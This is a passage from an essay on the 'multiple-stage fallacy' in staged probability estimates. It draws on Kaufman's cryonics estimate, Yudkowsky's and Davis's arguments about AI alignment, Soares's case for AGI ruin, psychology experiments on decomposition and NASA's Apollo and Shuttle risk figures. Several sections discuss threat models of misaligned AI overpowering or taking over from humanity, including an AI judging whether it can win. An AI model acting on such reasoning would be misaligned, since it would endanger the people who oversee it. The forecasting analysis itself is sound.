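The concession about imagined successes is the important one, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of Yudkowsky's post gave an example. By Kaufman's numbers, there was only about a 3% chance that the freezing and the storage would both go well. If they did, the explanation would probably be something other than luck, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Somebody would then be much more likely to have developed the technology for revival. The commenter thought that most of the later failure chances should therefore fall, though a few might rise, and that nobody could rethink the possible explanations for each of some thirty numbers. In the commenter's view, Kaufman had probably made this mistake without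 being horrendously wrong.

Kaufman also defended the method in general. He argued that breaking an uncertain outcome into steps makes people think each step through and helps counter the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do. On the method's track record, he noted that Yudkowsky had given two examples, one of which was the cryonics post (which no event has yet proved right or wrong). Kaufman's counterexample was the conversion funnel, in which a business predicts how many website visitors will buy something by estimating the share who get through each step and multiplying. He reported that such estimates do "pretty well", and much better than guessing the overall rate directly.

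The funnel is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it does not address the difficulty that Yudkowsky raised. A business can measure what share of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay. That share is already conditional on the earlier steps, because it counts only people who passed them, so nobody has to imagine those steps succeeding. The reviewer of a research agenda has no large set of past agendas that reached step four. Kaufman did not check how a collection of past staged forecasts had turned out, and he ends the post by asking readers for more examples, whether of success or failure.

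### Whether it is a fallacy

The chain rule is a theorem, so a staged estimate is correct if its conditional probabilities are correct and it accounts for every route to success. Some people seem to have taken the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to mean that the rule itself is false, a mistake jokingly called the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy".

Commenters under the repost of Yudkowsky's post disliked the name for a related reason. One asked whether the fallacy meant breaking an event into stages or making the particular mistakes that Yudkowsky lists. This commenter thought Yudkowsky had at least pointed to mistakes in Silver's case, but had treated the mere presence of multiple stages as an argument against Kaufman's estimate. Another said that once a pattern of reasoning has a name ending in "fallacy", people are tempted to point at an example and feel no need to say what is wrong with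 it. A third thought the "other" categories in the cryonics estimate carried too much weight, and wasn't sure that any of Yudkowsky's three errors covered this.

Practice among good forecasters also counts slightly against the label. The same discussion quotes someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the "superforecasters". This person recalled that the top forecasters there used staged estimates "all the time" and that nobody thought the estimates inaccurate. The recollection is second-hand and comes without scores. Tournament questions also tend to resolve within months, so those forecasters could learn how far to adjust their later estimates. People who estimate the chances of research agendas seldom get that feedback.

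If the problem is middling probabilities, they also distort estimates that don't multiply the chances of success at each stage. TFD, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone overestimates the probability of each of many routes to an outcome and so makes the outcome look nearly certain. The error there is in the probabilities, and it would be odd to conclude that nobody should list routes.

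Yudkowsky replies that the method fails in practice, whatever its standing in theory. In *Hero Licensing* he says he has never seen an informal breakdown of this kind help anyone find the truth, even when it supported a conclusion he shares, and that the method isn't worth repairing. He prefers a direct estimate from someone who knows the subject and has practised betting. The evidence he offers is his own experience. He says he would change his mind if he saw a breakdown procedure whose 90% intervals contain the truth nine times in ten and are narrower than his own.

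Yudkowsky's own example doesn't fit his argument well. Before listing any factors, Pat had put the novel's chance of great success at 0.1%. The staged estimate came to 5%, fifty times higher and within a factor of two of the author's 10%. Pat was being generous and had left out how readers would react, and Yudkowsky wrote both parts, but breaking the question into stages still brought the two sides closer together.

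### What a critic has to show

Someone who accuses a particular estimate of the multiple-stage fallacy has to find the number that is wrong. A low overall probability is not evidence of a mistake, since most ambitious projects fail, and neither is the fact that something improbable once happened. How to find the wrong number depends on what the estimator did.

If the numbers are marginal probabilities, the critic needs a reason to think that the parts are correlated, such as a theory or method that several of them rely on. The correlation also has to be positive. If the parts compete for staff, correcting the error lowers the agenda's estimated chance of success.

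If the estimator says that the numbers are already conditional, as Kaufman did, repeating that one should condition is no answer. The critic has to take a stage, say what would probably have brought about the successes before it, and argue for a different number in that light. The commenter who imagined a thriving cryonics industry got most of the way there, but didn't say how much lower the later failure chances should be. (A critic who relies on another route to the outcome likewise has to name the route and say how likely it is.)

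The corrections must then be large enough to change the decision. Suppose a funder needs a 10% chance of success to break even, and the reviewer who gave five components 50% each puts the total at 3.1%. Raising the second number to 82%, as the shared-cause model requires, lifts the total to 5.1%. Raising the third to 89% lifts it to 9.1%, and the funder should still decline. The decision changes only once the critic has also justified raising the fourth to 90%, which brings the total to 16%.

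## How the choice of stages moves the answer

The estimate depends on how people divide the agenda into stages, although it shouldn't. Dividing an outcome into fifty stages rather than five doesn't change its probability, so each of the fifty conditional probabilities should be closer to 100%. But people tend to give small stages about the same probability as large ones, so a longer list produces a lower estimate.

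### Twenty-four parts at 95% each

Zack M. Davis shows how strong this effect can be in *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about the difficulty of alignment. Suppose the correct probability of some claim is 90%, and someone who wants it to look unlikely splits it into 24 smaller claims that must all be true. If each smaller claim is given a 95% chance, which sounds generous, the product is 29%. Each would need a probability of about 99.6% for the product to be 90%, and few people would be willing to assign a probability that high.

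Davis takes the need for such extreme numbers as a sign that the parts aren't independent and that the split was a poor one. But the conditional probabilities have to average about 99.6% whether or not the parts are independent, because the chain rule always holds. Dependence matters because it allows 95% to be the correct marginal probability for each claim. Suppose conditions have a 90% chance of being favourable, in which case all 24 claims are true. Otherwise, each claim independently has a 50% chance of being true. Each claim then has a marginal probability of 95%, and the probability that all 24 are true is about 90%. The conditional probabilities start at 95%, rise to 97.4% for the second claim and 98.6% for the third, and reach 99.99% by the tenth.

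If someone is reluctant to go above a certain number for any stage, the length of the list puts a ceiling on the total:

| Highest number the estimator will write | Ceiling with 5 parts | With 10 parts | With 24 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32.8% | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 8.0% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 29.2% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 78.6% |

Arbital uses the Trump forecast to illustrate the reluctance to assign high probabilities to individual stages. When prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination in late March 2016, they must have implied something like an 80% chance that he would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would be nominated at the convention if he did. Without a market price as support, anyone offering those two numbers might have sounded overconfident.

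Even a 99% estimate for each stage can be too low when there are many stages. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI for a century, one year at a time. This person knows nothing in particular about 2093 and feels that 99% is reasonable for that year. Multiplying a hundred such estimates gives a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance of extinction, though the calculation uses no evidence about AI.

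None of this justifies writing 99.6% by default. If each of 24 parts really has a 95% chance of working given that the earlier ones worked, the chance that all of them work is 29%.

### Yudkowsky's own list

Davis's dialogue applies the charge to arguments like Yudkowsky's own. Its pessimist, Doomimir, worries about the change from AI systems too weak to overpower humanity, whose faults people can still correct, to systems strong enough for a fault to be fatal. Doomimir supposes that two dozen things differ between the two situations. In Doomimir's view, even if researchers foresee three-quarters of them, some of the solutions will fail on the first critical try, and nobody will have prepared for the remaining quarter.

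The other character, Simplicia, asks whether this is a multiple-stage fallacy. By the same method, someone could have argued that AI would never make pictures people enjoy, since a model has to get hands, birds, composition and colours right. Those problems turned out not to be independent, and AI now makes such pictures. Simplicia asks for a version of the argument that doesn't rely on 24 separate things each needing a 99.6% chance. Doomimir calls the question stupid, and the dialogue ends without an answer.

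One reader replied that nobody got image generation right on the first try. The early generators were bad, and developers could improve them gradually because a bad picture does little harm. So the example supports the claim that such problems are correlated, but it doesn't show that people can solve them all on the first try.

Another commenter accepted the chain rule and considered what earlier successes imply about later ones. A team that keeps noticing and fixing problems has shown that it can repair them, but also that it doesn't prevent them, so its record *lowers* the probability that it will prevent the one that can't be repaired. There is somewhat more hope for a team that has prevented every minor problem so far. The right conditional probability therefore depends on how the earlier parts succeeded as well as on whether they did.

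Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) makes an argument closer to what Simplicia wanted. People can only experiment safely on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, so any plan for surviving a stronger AI has to carry over from those experiments. A sufficiently intelligent AI can also work out whether it is strong enough to win. Yudkowsky compares relying on such experiments to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. This one difference between the weaker and stronger AI could defeat many safeguards at once, so the argument doesn't require a long list of independent obstacles.

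That answers the charge, but it also makes the conclusion depend heavily on how much of what people learn from weaker AI applies to stronger AI. A commenter on the essay called this a quantitative disagreement and thought the essay gave no basis for estimating the quantities.

Nate Soares (2022) addresses the same objection in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He puts the chance of ruin from AI above 90% and lists what would have to go right to avoid it. He agrees that the items are correlated, especially through how competent the world is, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. He adds that however many problems he lists, his estimate of that chance can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

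That floor holds only if a competent world would be sure to solve every problem. If it had an independent 95% chance of solving each of twenty problems, it would have only a 36% chance of solving all of them, and each added problem would lower the estimate further.

### Lists that make the total too low

Some stages turn out to be optional. Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place. The probability for such a stage should be the chance that it never comes up plus the chance that it comes up and goes well. If there had been a one-in-five chance of a contested convention and even odds of Trump winning it, the right probability for the sixth stage would have been 90% rather than 50%.

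Alignment researchers also disagree about which steps are optional. Developers train a neural network with a loss function, a formula that scores the network's outputs and so determines how training changes the network. One well-known plan is to find a loss function that captures what people want (outer alignment) and then make the AI care only about that objective (inner alignment). Alex Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that neither step is necessary. He compares the loss function to a chisel, which can shape a statue without looking like it.

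Turner also suspects that finding such a loss function is harder than the entire alignment problem. A necessary step can't be harder than the whole problem, because the whole can't be more likely to succeed than a part it needs. Anyone who shares Turner's view would therefore have to drop it from the list of required steps. The two steps could still make up one of several workable plans, but multiplying their chances would then estimate that plan's chance of success, not the chance of solving alignment by any route.

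Naming a component after one method leads to a similar mistake. In the invented deception agenda, suppose the group could replace its detector with one built on a different principle, and each version had an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 75%. If all five components have an alternative like this, the agenda's chance of success rises from 3.1% to 23.7%, although the gain would be smaller if a shared cause could make both versions of a component fail.

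Humanity might also survive without completing the listed stages. Soares mentions whole-brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain on a computer, as a way humanity might avoid the alignment problem altogether. Humanity's chance of survival is at least as high as the chance that such a route works, however many stages are listed. That route should not count toward one research agenda's chance of success, since the agenda would have contributed nothing to it.

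A list of stages can count the same difficulty more than once. Soares's list includes avoiding team splits that spread the technology to other organisations, leaks of the technology, and leaks of the insights behind it. Soares doesn't multiply probabilities for these, but someone who gave the team a 70% chance of avoiding each and multiplied would get 34%. If good security inside the organisation would prevent all three, the answer should be close to 70%. Conditioning each stage on the earlier ones removes the error, because anyone who has already assumed that the team keeps its technology secret should put the chance that it also keeps its insights secret near 100%.

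Finally, an excellent component may make up for a poor one. Soares notes that sufficiently good technical solutions might remove the need for good teamwork or coordination between countries. Suppose the reading tool and the detector in the deception agenda are each equally likely to turn out poor, adequate or excellent, independently. Each has a 2/3 chance of being at least adequate, so the chance that both are is 4/9, or 44%. But if an excellent detector works even with poor descriptions from the reading tool, and a poor detector works when the descriptions are excellent, two more of the nine combinations succeed, and the chance rises to 6/9, or 67%.

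### Lists that make the total too high

No list can include a component that nobody has thought of. In 1993 NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess, as Yudkowsky recounts it, is that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidizer vapours, which built up in the feed lines during eleven months without gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. The probe was lost even though NASA's engineers understood the physics well and had experience with earlier probes.

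A reviewer can allow for missing components without knowing what they are. Suppose the deception agenda is equally likely to be missing zero, one or two components, and each missing component has a 50% chance of working. The reviewer should then multiply the overall estimate by the average of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which lowers it from 3.1% to 1.8%. Few people make any such allowance, and *Fault Trees* describes experiments in which people were quite insensitive to what a list of possible faults had left out.

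The parts may also work separately but not together. NASA permanently lost contact with its Viking 1 lander after six years on Mars, when a software update meant to protect the ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. In the deception agenda, the training method might change a network in ways that make the reading tool's descriptions inaccurate, even though both had passed all their own tests.

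A list of stages needs an entry, preferably only one, for the chance that the parts work together given that each works alone. Five components form ten pairs, so a reviewer who gave each pair a 95% chance of working together would cut the total estimate by about 40%. That cut might be right, but it might also repeat Davis's problem with pairs instead of parts.

Another fault is defining success in one component too weakly for the next component to work. Turner's essay quotes Christiano describing outer alignment as finding an objective that captures what humans want "well enough to be getting on with". Christiano adds that ideally the objective would capture this exactly. A reviewer might give the weaker version a good chance, but the next step of the plan is to build an AI that pursues only that objective. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective can be satisfied in ways unrelated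 to what people wanted, and a capable AI would look for them. The first step could therefore meet the weaker standard and still produce an objective that is unsafe to use in the second.

In the deception agenda, the reviewer may have given the reading tool a 50% chance of describing *most* of what a network computes, but the theorem needs a complete description. If the tool has a 20% chance of producing one, the total falls from 3.1% to 1.25%.

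The estimate also depends on how success is defined for the whole agenda. Joe Carlsmith writes in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* that the standard can be quite hazy. When he first read about the subject, he pictured AI systems to which people would happily hand almost any amount of power. He now thinks this is the wrong standard, and one of the goals he considers instead is avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. A list written for the first goal, which is more demanding, could include several components that avoiding a takeover doesn't require.

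When components share a deadline, each can look safe on its own even though the agenda as a whole may miss it. Soares says that researchers will need either a lot of time or problems that don't require much serial effort, meaning work that has to happen in sequence. Suppose five components each take one year or three years, with equal probability, and the deadline is nine years away. Each component, judged alone, is certain to be ready in time, so multiplying the five probabilities gives 100%. If researchers have to finish each component before starting the next, they meet the deadline only if no more than two take three years, which has a 50% chance. If they can work on all five at once, they finish within three years.

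### Errors that lean the same way

Even with a perfect list, an estimator can make correlated errors, mistakes that push several of the numbers in the same direction. Suppose the components of the deception agenda are independent and each has a 50% chance, which gives the agenda a 3.1% chance of success. An advocate who puts every component at 60% gets 7.8%, while a sceptic who puts every component at 40% gets 1.0%. Their seemingly ordinary disagreement of 20 percentage points on each component makes their estimates for the agenda differ by a factor of more than seven.

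If the errors went in different directions, they would mostly cancel. For example, three components at 60% and two at 40% give 3.5%. But an advocate's errors have common sources, such as admiration for the team or a general belief that hard problems can be solved with effort. The errors can share a source even when the components are unrelated.

The choice of stages widens the gap. Arbital observes that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, and an advocate will be tempted to list fewer. An advocate who divides the agenda into three components at 60% each gets an overall chance of 21.6%, while a sceptic who lists seven at 40% each gets 0.16%. These totals differ by a factor of about 130, even though each of the ten estimates behind them looks moderate.

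A reviewer who suspects an error of this kind but doesn't know its direction should still revise the original total, because uncertainty about a common error acts like a shared cause. If the components' true chances are equally likely to be all 40% or all 60%, the total is 4.4%, as in the shared-cause model with those figures.

### When any one item is enough

The same habits can produce the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, an inflated estimate of the chance that *at least one* thing on a list will happen. If ten routes to success each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being true, that chance is 10%. Adding the ten chances together gives 100%, which is right only if no two of the routes can both succeed.

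The same is true of lists of ways to fail. A 5% chance of failure at each of 24 points gives a 71% chance of at least one failure, which is the complement of Davis's 29% chance of success. Someone who argues that many things must go right may be doing the same calculation as someone who argues that any of many things could go wrong.

People making this kind of argument rarely give numbers and more often just call the case disjunctive. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses the word in arguing that AI capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform humans, because it might have many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of them would be enough. A second advantage adds less to the argument if the doubts about the first also apply to it. Someone who thinks that slow laboratory experiments limit scientific progress will doubt that either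 greater speed or better mathematics would be enough, and listing more mental abilities shouldn't change that person's mind much.

Each item also has to be enough by itself. In a reply to Soares's post, a commenter called titotal objected that misaligned AI leads to ruin only if it can defeat humanity, a premise that the post never stated. If that premise had a 50% chance, a 71% chance of misaligned AI would become a 35% chance of ruin. (Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied with reasons for thinking the premise very likely.)

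### Testing a list

A reviewer can test whether a component is necessary by supposing that it has failed and trying to describe how the agenda could still succeed. If the description is believable, the component is optional or another one can make up for it. If the reviewer gives the whole agenda a higher chance of success than one of its components, either that component isn't necessary or one of the estimates is wrong.

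To test whether the list is sufficient, the reviewer supposes that every component has succeeded, exactly as the list defines success and no better, and then judges the chance of the payoff. Anything below 100% points to a missing component, a problem in combining the parts or a definition that is too weak. The answers to both tests fit into one formula:

P(payoff) = P(all work) × P(payoff, given that all work) + P(some fail) × P(payoff, given that some fail)

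Suppose there is a 3.1% chance that all five components work, and the payoff has a 70% chance if they do and a 2% chance if any of them fail. The first case contributes 2.2% and the second 1.9%, for a total of 4.1%. The second case contributes nearly half of the total because at least one component fails about 97% of the time. When the product of a long list is tiny, the reviewer may learn more by thinking about how the list could be wrong than by refining the numbers on it.

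Merging two components and estimating them afresh tests whether the original numbers came from judgement or from habit. A reviewer who gave the theorem 50%, and the detector 50% given the theorem, can treat the pair as one component, "a detector with a proof behind it". The estimate for that component should be 25%. If it is 40%, and the reviewer still gives the theorem 50%, the detector's conditional number should have been 80%, and the agenda's total rises to 5%. Splitting a component provides the same test. If the reading tool becomes "a tool for small networks" and "a version for the largest ones, given the first", the two numbers should still multiply to 50%, as two estimates of about 70% would. A reviewer who gives each part 50% halves the agenda's estimated chance of success just by splitting the component.

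Reordering the list shouldn't change the total either, so the reviewer can use whichever order is easiest to judge. If the components share a cause, it helps to list that cause first, on its own line. A reviewer who writes 50% beside "the problem is tractable" and 90% beside each of the five components gets the earlier model's 29.5% without having to track what each success implies about the problem.

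## How accurate staged estimates have been

Yudkowsky argues that people who make staged estimates set the stage numbers too low, and would do better to judge the whole outcome at once. But psychologists have found that judging the whole outcome at once tends to produce estimates that are too high.

### Guessing at a conjunction

Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, offered people a choice of bets. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times running from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred to bet on the seven draws, although that bet wins only 48% of the time.

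In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained that people have this preference because they start from the 90% chance of a single draw and don't adjust far enough down. They expected the same error to make planners too optimistic about projects that need a series of things to go right, such as developing a new product, even when each step is likely to succeed.

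Bar-Hillel's finding is the main psychological argument for splitting up a conjunctive agenda. Participants were told the exact chance of each draw, and the draws were independent, so they could only make mistakes in combining the chances. The finding is a good reason for calculating the product instead of guessing it, but it doesn't show that a reviewer's estimates for a theorem and a detector will be accurate.

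*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports another experiment, closer to real forecasting, with professional forecasters at a conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Their estimates were about three times as high, even though the combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the combination easier to believe. A well-written research proposal has much the same effect because it presents each result as leading to the next.

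When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many people out of 100 fitted a description, rather than what percentage did, far fewer respondents made the mistake of giving a combination a higher figure than one of its parts. Someone estimating an agenda's chance of success directly could likewise ask how many of 100 comparable agendas would succeed.

### Longer lists of ways to fail

Tversky and Derek Koehler found a related effect in lists of alternatives. Their *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is:

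P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A. Listing the possibilities A covers tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of cases they had overlooked or makes the cases more vivid.

In one experiment, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. If listing the ways a research agenda could fail raised its estimated chance of failure by the same amount, its estimated chance of success would fall from 42% to 27% without any new evidence. Kaufman's list of 31 ways for cryonics to fail breaks failure down in this way.

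But more than nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so the longer list brought the students closer to the truth. Listing failures improves an estimate only if the original estimate of failure was too low. Support theory also deals with alternatives, any one of which is enough, so it doesn't directly predict what happens when people split success into parts that are all necessary.

Decision analysts have another way to split a probability, called conditioned assessment, which Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher examined in a 1996 paper. The estimator chooses a background event B that bears on the outcome A, judges A with and without it, and takes the weighted average:

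P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

In the shared-cause model of the deception agenda, B is the problem being tractable, and the detector's chance of success is ½ × 90% + ½ × 10%, or 50%. If the reviewer writes 95% where the right number is 90%, that chance rises only to 52.5%, because averaging dampens the error. Multiplying compounds the error, so the same mistake on all five components raises the agenda's chance of success from 29.5% to 38.7%. Evidence that conditioned assessment works well for single events therefore doesn't automatically apply to a product of five.

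### Experiments with quantities

Much of the experimental work on multiplying parts has had people estimate quantities, because the right answers can be looked up. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 students problems such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students answered directly. The rest answered smaller questions, such as what percentage of people smoked cigarettes and how many they smoked a day, from which a total could be calculated.

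The median error of the decomposed estimates was significantly smaller than that of the direct estimates in nine of 13 comparisons, and larger in only one. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

However, the experimenters helped the students by writing the smaller questions and picking ones that people would know something about. In a side test on two problems, 11 students who had to devise their own breakdown did worse on both than 11 who received a ready-made one. The groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant, but the comparison is relevant because reviewers of research agendas usually have to devise their own breakdown.

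A later study, *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), was less encouraging. MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting a problem helps only when the answer is both extreme and very uncertain. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. The table shows the typical factor by which estimates were too high or too low, where 1.0 is perfect.

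| Quantity | Correct answer | Error of direct estimates | Error of decomposed estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
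| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition reduced the error for five of the six large quantities, but only the gains for area, accidents and wheat were statistically significant. It made the estimates worse for three of the four small quantities.

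MacGregor and Armstrong expect splitting an estimate into parts to work when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, and with five such parts it is about 150% too high. The immigration problem didn't meet the second condition, because people disagreed about the parts as much as about the total.

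These results are weak evidence about research agendas. Participants in the experiments estimated quantities, not chances of success, and the results don't test Yudkowsky's claim about the direction of the error. At least three-quarters of the decomposed immigration estimates were too high, whereas adding a stage to a probability estimate can't raise the total, because it multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1.

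If the rule about extreme values applied to probabilities at all, it would also count against most staged estimates. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to have similar trouble with tiny numbers such as one in 10 million, but they didn't test any. An agenda with a 3% or 30% chance is far from that range, so it would fall among the cases where splitting the problem often made estimates less accurate.

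Decomposition made people slightly less confident. Those who answered directly expected 38.9% of their estimates to be within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% were. Those who worked from parts expected 32.6% to be that close, and 9.0% were. Both groups were badly overconfident, so a reviewer shouldn't take the effort of estimating each part separately as evidence of accuracy.

### The missing comparison

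*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines whether people forecast better by multiplying the probabilities of stages than by estimating the outcome directly. The post relies on a 2006 survey of forecasting research by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that researchers had seldom compared forecasts made in parts with forecasts made directly. The successes they describe come mainly from time series. For example, forecasters did better when they judged a series' trend and seasonal pattern separately and then combined them, which is a very different task from multiplying the chances that a theorem is true and that a detector works.

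Lawrence and colleagues also warned that splitting an estimate can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when the number of judgements tires people. They thought many proposals for decomposition rested on faith or on the audit trail a breakdown leaves. An audit trail gave Kaufman's critics particular numbers to argue about, which is useful even if the total is no more accurate.

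The post concluded that the evidence in favour of multiplying was weak. A commenter replied that the evidence against it in the same survey was equally weak, and the post's author changed the title to reflect this. Another commenter expected the answer to be "it depends", because every breakdown ends in parts that people must estimate without breaking them down further.

### Apollo's 5%

Without controlled comparisons, people tend to argue from cases. The most striking is NASA's Apollo programme, for which an agency risk assessment put the chance of success at less than 5%. Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the head of NASA thought the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the numerical work. NASA then made six of its seven attempted moon landings. The exception, Apollo 13, turned back after an oxygen tank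 exploded, but its crew survived. Apollo's only deaths were three astronauts killed in a launch pad fire during a rehearsal.

NASA's later accounts don't give the method behind the 5% estimate. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners* (Stamatelatos, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2002) introduces the story with "Legend has it" and refers to a calculation "of some sort". The second edition drops the legend and calls the early estimates "disappointingly low (and suspect)".

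*Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) quotes a different figure, calculated by the team that planned the Apollo system. The team expected to lose 30 astronauts for every three it brought home. With crews of three, that is one successful return in eleven, or 9%. This may have been a separate calculation or an answer to a different question.

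Because the stages, their probabilities and the treatment of dependence are all missing, nobody can use Apollo to show that multiplying marginal probabilities was the mistake. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) attributes the low results to the analysts' use of cautious failure rates instead of average ones, because they were unsure how often each subsystem would fail.

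In an invented example, a spacecraft has 30 subsystems that fail independently, and the best estimate is that each works 99% of the time, which gives the spacecraft a 74% chance of working. If the analyst writes 90% for each subsystem to be on the safe side, that chance falls to 4%. No single estimate looks outrageous, and an engineer might call each one prudent, but the analyst has deliberately introduced correlated errors by lowering them all.

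How wrong the 5% estimate was depends on what it measured. If it was the chance of success for each mission, and the missions were independent, the probability of at least six successes in seven was about one in ten million. But it could have reflected doubt about the whole programme. Suppose there was a 5% chance that NASA could build a system that worked nine times in ten, and otherwise every mission would fail. The average chance per mission would still be just under 5%, but the probability of at least six successes would be about 4%. The seven missions had the same design and the same engineers, so they weren't seven separate tests of the estimate.

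Jones argues that the frightening calculation made Apollo's engineers concentrate on reducing risk, through careful mission planning and a culture in which anyone could challenge a design. If so, the estimate might have been right about the programme as it stood, and wrong about the missions only because people acted on it. A research team could likewise make a reviewer's estimate wrong by redesigning the component the reviewer thought least likely to work.

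The reply is plausible, but the planning team's calculation had already allowed for good engineering by assuming that everything from propulsion to life support would work at least as well as it ever had. The launch-pad fire would also have alarmed people without any calculation, and Jones himself gives it much of the credit for the effort that followed. The alarm and the overcautious inputs may both have contributed to the gap, but without the original calculation there is no way to tell how much each did.

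### The Shuttle's 1 in 100,000

NASA's estimates for its next crewed spacecraft, the Space Shuttle, erred in the opposite direction. Before the Challenger accident in 1986, the agency's management put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman reported the disagreement in an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. He argued that confirming a risk as low as management's would take an inordinate number of flights, whereas a much higher risk would show up in problems and near failures.

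Two of the Shuttle's 135 flights ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. The chance of two or more such losses would be about one in a million if the risk per flight were 1 in 100,000, and 39% if it were 1 in 100.

Some of the official figures came from staged calculations, which went wrong because of their inputs. One study found that solid-fuel boosters had historically failed about once in 40 launches. According to Jones, the NASA sponsor disregarded this rate and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". An Air Force review estimated the rate at around 1 in 100. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe other early studies that had to rely on NASA's experts, who put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 without a formal analysis. Those studies estimated the risk for the whole Shuttle at one in several thousand.

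A hot gas leak through a booster joint destroyed Challenger, and the estimate for the boosters alone can greatly change the total risk. Suppose everything else has a 1 in 3,000 chance of destroying the vehicle. If the boosters' chance is 1 in 100,000, the total risk is about 1 in 2,900. If it is 1 in 100, the total risk is about 1 in 97.

After the accident, NASA returned to probabilistic risk analysis, which calculates a system's chance of failure from data about its parts and how they interact. A study for the launch of the Galileo space probe gave a median risk of 1 in 78 per flight. A fuller study in 1995 gave a range from 1 in 76 to 1 in 230. The shuttle was eventually lost on two of 135 flights, or 1 in 68. This is slightly worse than the 1995 range but compatible with most of it, since even a risk of 1 in 230 would have given a 12% chance of two or more losses.

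This is the most favourable evidence here for staged estimates. The analysts had years of data, methods developed in the nuclear industry, and one lost Shuttle to learn from, but the 1995 study still left out components they assumed to be harmless. Earlier work had shown that parts outside the most critical category could account for as much as 30% of the risk, so leaving them out makes a system look safer than it is.

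NASA's risk estimates also fell again as successful flights accumulated. Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary* on the loss of Columbia in 2003 gives the agency's stated risk as 1 in 145. Some fall was reasonable, because NASA had redesigned the boosters after Challenger. Broad (2005) reported in The New York Times that by 2005 the agency had returned to about 1 in 100, more than twice an estimate it had issued before the Columbia accident.

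Columbia is also a case of one part damaging another. Insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and broke the heat shield on the wing. Two years earlier, Paté-Cornell and Dillon had used this combination to illustrate why analysts need to look at the system from the top down. One NASA centre managed the tank and another managed the tiles. A list of parts with a separate probability for each would have had no obvious place for the danger. But a risk study in the early 1990s had found it by asking what could hit the tiles.

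Jones blames both Shuttle accidents on the decision to abandon risk analysis during Apollo, because designers then accepted risks that nobody had added up. This probably overstates the influence of risk estimates. By Jones's own account, the Shuttle had weak support in Congress and had to promise cheap, frequent flights to survive. When analysts did produce an unwelcome risk estimate for the boosters, NASA replaced it.

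### From rockets to research agendas

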